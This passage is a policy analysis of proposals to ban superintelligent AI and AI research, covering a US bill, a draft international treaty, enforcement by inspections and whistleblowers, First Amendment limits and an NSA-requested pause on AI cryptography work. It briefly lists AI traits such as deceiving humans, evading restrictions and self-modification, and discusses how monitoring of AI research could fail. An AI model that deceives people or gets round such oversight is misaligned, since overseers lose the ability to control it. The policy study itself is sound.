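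The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States in September 2026, uses a different kind of definition, based on what a system can do. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They seem to have dropped the word "match" by the time they unveiled the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The destruction clause is very close to MIRI's definition of ASI.

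The bill also forbids anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify the system's own functions.

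Del Schlangen, who wrote the Reason article, objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Schlangen adds that the sponsors describe today's models in their press release as able to automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. Casar says that it would not pause all AI, and he has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But a general-purpose model used in medicine could have one of the forbidden traits as easily as any other model.

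Schlangen's complaint about "greatly" applies equally to MIRI's "dramatically". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. Schlangen thinks people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. They could also argue about whether a training method that halves the computation meets MIRI's "dramatically" standard.

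The bill's prohibition, as Reason describes it, applies to systems, so someone could apparently publish a much better training method without breaking it. MIRI's draft is largely meant to prevent that. The bill would, however, cover an existing model that became able to automate AI research through clever prompting, and Article VIII might not. But banning systems by their traits depends on testing finished systems, which MIRI wanted to avoid.

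Some lawmakers want a bill that targets only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Casar said in November that such a "skinny bill" would be an important priority for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI.

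A milder American proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI's ability to improve AI. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, its sponsors present it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Act is closer to MIRI's Controlled class than to a ban. It would also start producing the measurements regulators would need to define words like "greatly" or "dramatically" numerically.

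## Detecting banned research and the legal obstacles to banning it

Article IX of the November 2025 draft requires each government to enforce the research rules at home, through either a new agency or an existing one. The agency gets to know the researchers whose work comes close to Restricted Research and tells them where the limits are. It punishes people who break the rules, heavily enough to deter others. It also runs a secure system for reporting and containing forbidden discoveries made by accident, and shares those reports with the CTB's Research Controls division.

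Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, citing the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest governments might explore widening the law on crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build ASI. But harsh penalties could discourage people from reporting accidents. Article IX doesn't grant immunity to researchers who come forward, and it won't always be clear whether a discovery was accidental or came from taking a project a bit too far.

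The Research Controls division would check that governments enforce the ban. Article IX suggests some methods but leaves the division free to choose. American and Chinese officials could interview people who once did restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields, and a representative of the interviewee's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The division could also track where these people work and place American and Chinese auditors inside risky organizations, such as former AI labs. The article does not specify what happens if a researcher refuses to talk.

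The International Science and Technology Center is a precedent for tracking researchers' jobs. Several governments founded it in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. A halt could leave many AI researchers unemployed, so Scher and colleagues think incentives could be useful as well as penalties.

### Whistleblowers, inspections and code checks

Article X protects anyone who in good faith provides credible evidence of a violation, including banned research. Governments may not fire, prosecute or otherwise punish whistleblowers, and they must offer them and their families asylum. Non-disclosure agreements do not bind whistleblowers. International nuclear safeguards have no such protection, which Scher and colleagues regard as a weakness. They are less sure about cash rewards, because a government might see them as paying its citizens to defect.

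The article also provides for challenge inspections, in which a government must open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Inspections also work better for chips than for research, because a small research group could hide its notes in a day, while a data centre would be hard to empty in that time. The two countries would therefore depend a good deal on their own intelligence agencies, and Article X requires the CTB to give them everything it learns.

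The most concrete check on research comes from the training rules. If inspectors comparing a developer's code with the AI Technique Whitelist found a novel method, Scher and colleagues would treat it as evidence that someone had done restricted research. It wouldn't be proof, since Article VIII seems to permit small improvements. The CTB may also test finished models under Article XIII. If a model were far more capable than expected from its FLOP count, inspectors could suspect a better method even if the code had looked ordinary. Both checks work only on declared training runs.

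### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable partly because few people can do the research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They give several estimates of the number, most of them rough.

| Group | Estimate | How the authors got it |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Probably hundreds | Common belief, and an interview with David Luan of Amazon, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget |
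| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models add up to 2,708, and some companies publish no list |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate with no stated derivation |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | The workforces of ten companies add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 4.8 million students of one online course |

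Interviewing 5,000 people once every three months would take officials about 80 interviews per working day, which two large governments could manage. Interviewing 70,000 people would take over 1,100 per working day. The hardware figure includes every employee of companies such as Samsung and Huawei, and Scher and colleagues think only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers. They suggest that governments could save money by monitoring chip companies instead of individuals, because a small group would struggle to build a chip factory.

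The smaller software figures may be the wrong ones to use. Contributor lists show who builds large models with large clusters, which nobody would be doing under the treaty. Article VIII has to stop people from finding better methods on small hardware, and Barnett's catalogue of innovations suggests that small hardware is often enough to find them. The number of relevant researchers could therefore be closer to the number who attend conferences than to Luan's 150.

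Scher and colleagues argue that researchers generally want to be law-abiding and employed, so a government could achieve a lot just by ending funding and publication of banned research. They also expect a determined intelligence agency to notice most large secret projects, but admit that a smaller effort, for example on an alternative to machine learning, might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

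### When AI does the research

Interviews and job records are useful only if research depends on people. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of ASI by much. That judgement is far harder to maintain in late 2026. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research.

Cryptography provides further evidence. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Finding such weaknesses is difficult theoretical work that used to depend on a small number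 of specialists. If AI research also comes to depend less on specialists, a government short of experts could make up for it with chips, and an intelligence agency looking for a large team of scientists might not find one.

Governments would then have to police inference as well as training, because the AI might find algorithms efficient enough to compensate for the limits on hardware. Policing inference is harder. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could prevent training by allowing only slow cables. But limiting cable speed can't block banned research while allowing other inference, so inspectors would have to look at what people ask a model to do. A request to make code run faster could come from a bank or from a secret AI project. Inspectors would also see a great deal of private and commercial work.

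AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for instance to catch anyone trying to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough this monitoring is, and they warn that verifying inference might become impossible as models improve. A data centre can record everything a model writes, which makes automated research easier to inspect than a mathematician's unrecorded thoughts. But people can run publicly released models on small, unmonitored clusters.

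### Sanctions and force

Article XII lets a country act against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the state or group is trying to build ASI in violation of the treaty. Research banned under Article VIII can be grounds for action if its aim is ASI. Except in emergencies, countries must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they may sabotage computers, seize chips or carry out military strikes. The country that acts must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It doesn't need the Executive Council's permission, but the Council reviews the action and can respond if it finds the action disproportionate.

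These measures work much better against hardware than against research. A small group of researchers using ordinary computers has no data centre to disable. The evidence against them would also often be weak, perhaps one informant or some intercepted messages, which increases the risk of attacking the wrong target. Force is therefore more plausible as a backup for the chip limits than for the research ban.

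### The First Amendment

In the United States, courts could also strike down a research ban. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined a milder policy of classifying dangerous AI research and punishing anyone who publishes it. (Aaron Scher is also the draft treaty's first author.) Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing such a policy would probably be a prior restraint, meaning a government prohibition on speech before publication. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The phrase comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from printing a classified study. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because treaties can't override the Constitution.

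AI research fits this test badly. Publishing a better optimizer causes no immediate harm, but it makes later training cheaper, and one of those training runs might lead to a catastrophe. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one, and they think the government would need hard evidence.

The government could argue that an algorithm isn't speech. The best-known case is *Bernstein*, from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written, called Snuffle, as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal district court sided with him and treated his source code as speech. The appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only machines use. Mark and Scher apply the same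 distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights but probably does protect training algorithms, since engineers write these partly to communicate with each other. This is a problem for Article VIII, which is mostly about such methods. However, *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

The closest precedent in the government's favour is the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Only one court has directly considered whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a district judge in Wisconsin blocked it. The government dropped the case after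 another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. A ban on AI research would thus rely on one unreviewed decision about a weapon whose destructive power nobody doubted.

Licensing would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher think courts would probably let the government require approval for releasing AI models if the system had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and required the government to justify each refusal. Article VIII as written would do poorly on the first two conditions because it leaves "dramatically" undefined and sets no deadline for rulings, but American legislation could add a definition and a deadline. A ban on running certain experiments might also be easier to defend than a ban on publishing, since it regulates what people do rather than what they say, though it would miss research that takes only pen and paper.

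Congress would have to act in any case, because recent Supreme Court decisions require its clear authorization before an agency regulates a question of major economic or political importance. No agency has that authorization for AI research. Ordinary rulemaking is also slow. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one, with a month or more of public comment in between. The treaty's Director-General could change which research is restricted overnight, but American law might take most of a year to follow. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure.

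### What made earlier restrictions hold

Nuclear secrecy is the most successful of the precedents. It began with physicists, who in 1940 withheld several papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. After the war, governments enforced secrecy by law. This worked reasonably well, partly because censors could recognize the important information, such as the exact critical mass of plutonium. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States.

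The lasting obstacle for nuclear bomb makers has been getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which they need even if they know the design. Inspectors can look for the plants that make these materials. Chips play the same role in the AI treaty, but they are a less reliable obstacle because better algorithms reduce the number needed.

Export controls on encryption had no such obstacle to support them. The United States classified cryptography as a munition in 1954. By the 1990s, businesses needed strong encryption for the internet, and American companies were at a disadvantage because they could only export weakened versions of their software. Activists put encryption programs online for free and printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. The government lifted most of the controls by 2000. Scher and colleagues list these controls among the legal tools that a research ban could use, but their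 history is a warning, because training methods are also short texts with great commercial value. The main difference is that the treaty would include China, whereas the encryption controls were largely an American effort.

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how much a state can hide. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a program called Biopreparat for about two decades, with tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites, working on diseases such as anthrax and smallpox. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed this only in 1992. This weakens the claim that intelligence agencies would probably notice any large effort. But the convention has no verification system and had none of the inspections or whistleblower protections in the MIRI draft, and much of what the West learned about Biopreparat came from a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,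 who defected in 1989.

### The pause on cryptography research

A restriction on AI research may already be in force on a small scale. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, asked the two companies to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei reports that Google had also told the government about fast progress, and that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who say that all three complied, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

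The companies have said less in public. Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention a pause in their joint statement. They say they have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards are a form of control over inference. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

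According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

If the reports are right, a government can stop a line of AI-driven research within weeks, without a new law or a court case. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Only a few companies were involved, and they reported the discoveries themselves, so nobody had to detect anything. The danger was also easy to explain, since publishing a way to break common encryption could do immediate harm, which is much closer to what the First Amendment test requires. And the companies gave up little, because they don't earn their money by breaking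 codes, whereas Article VIII would require them to stop improving their main product.
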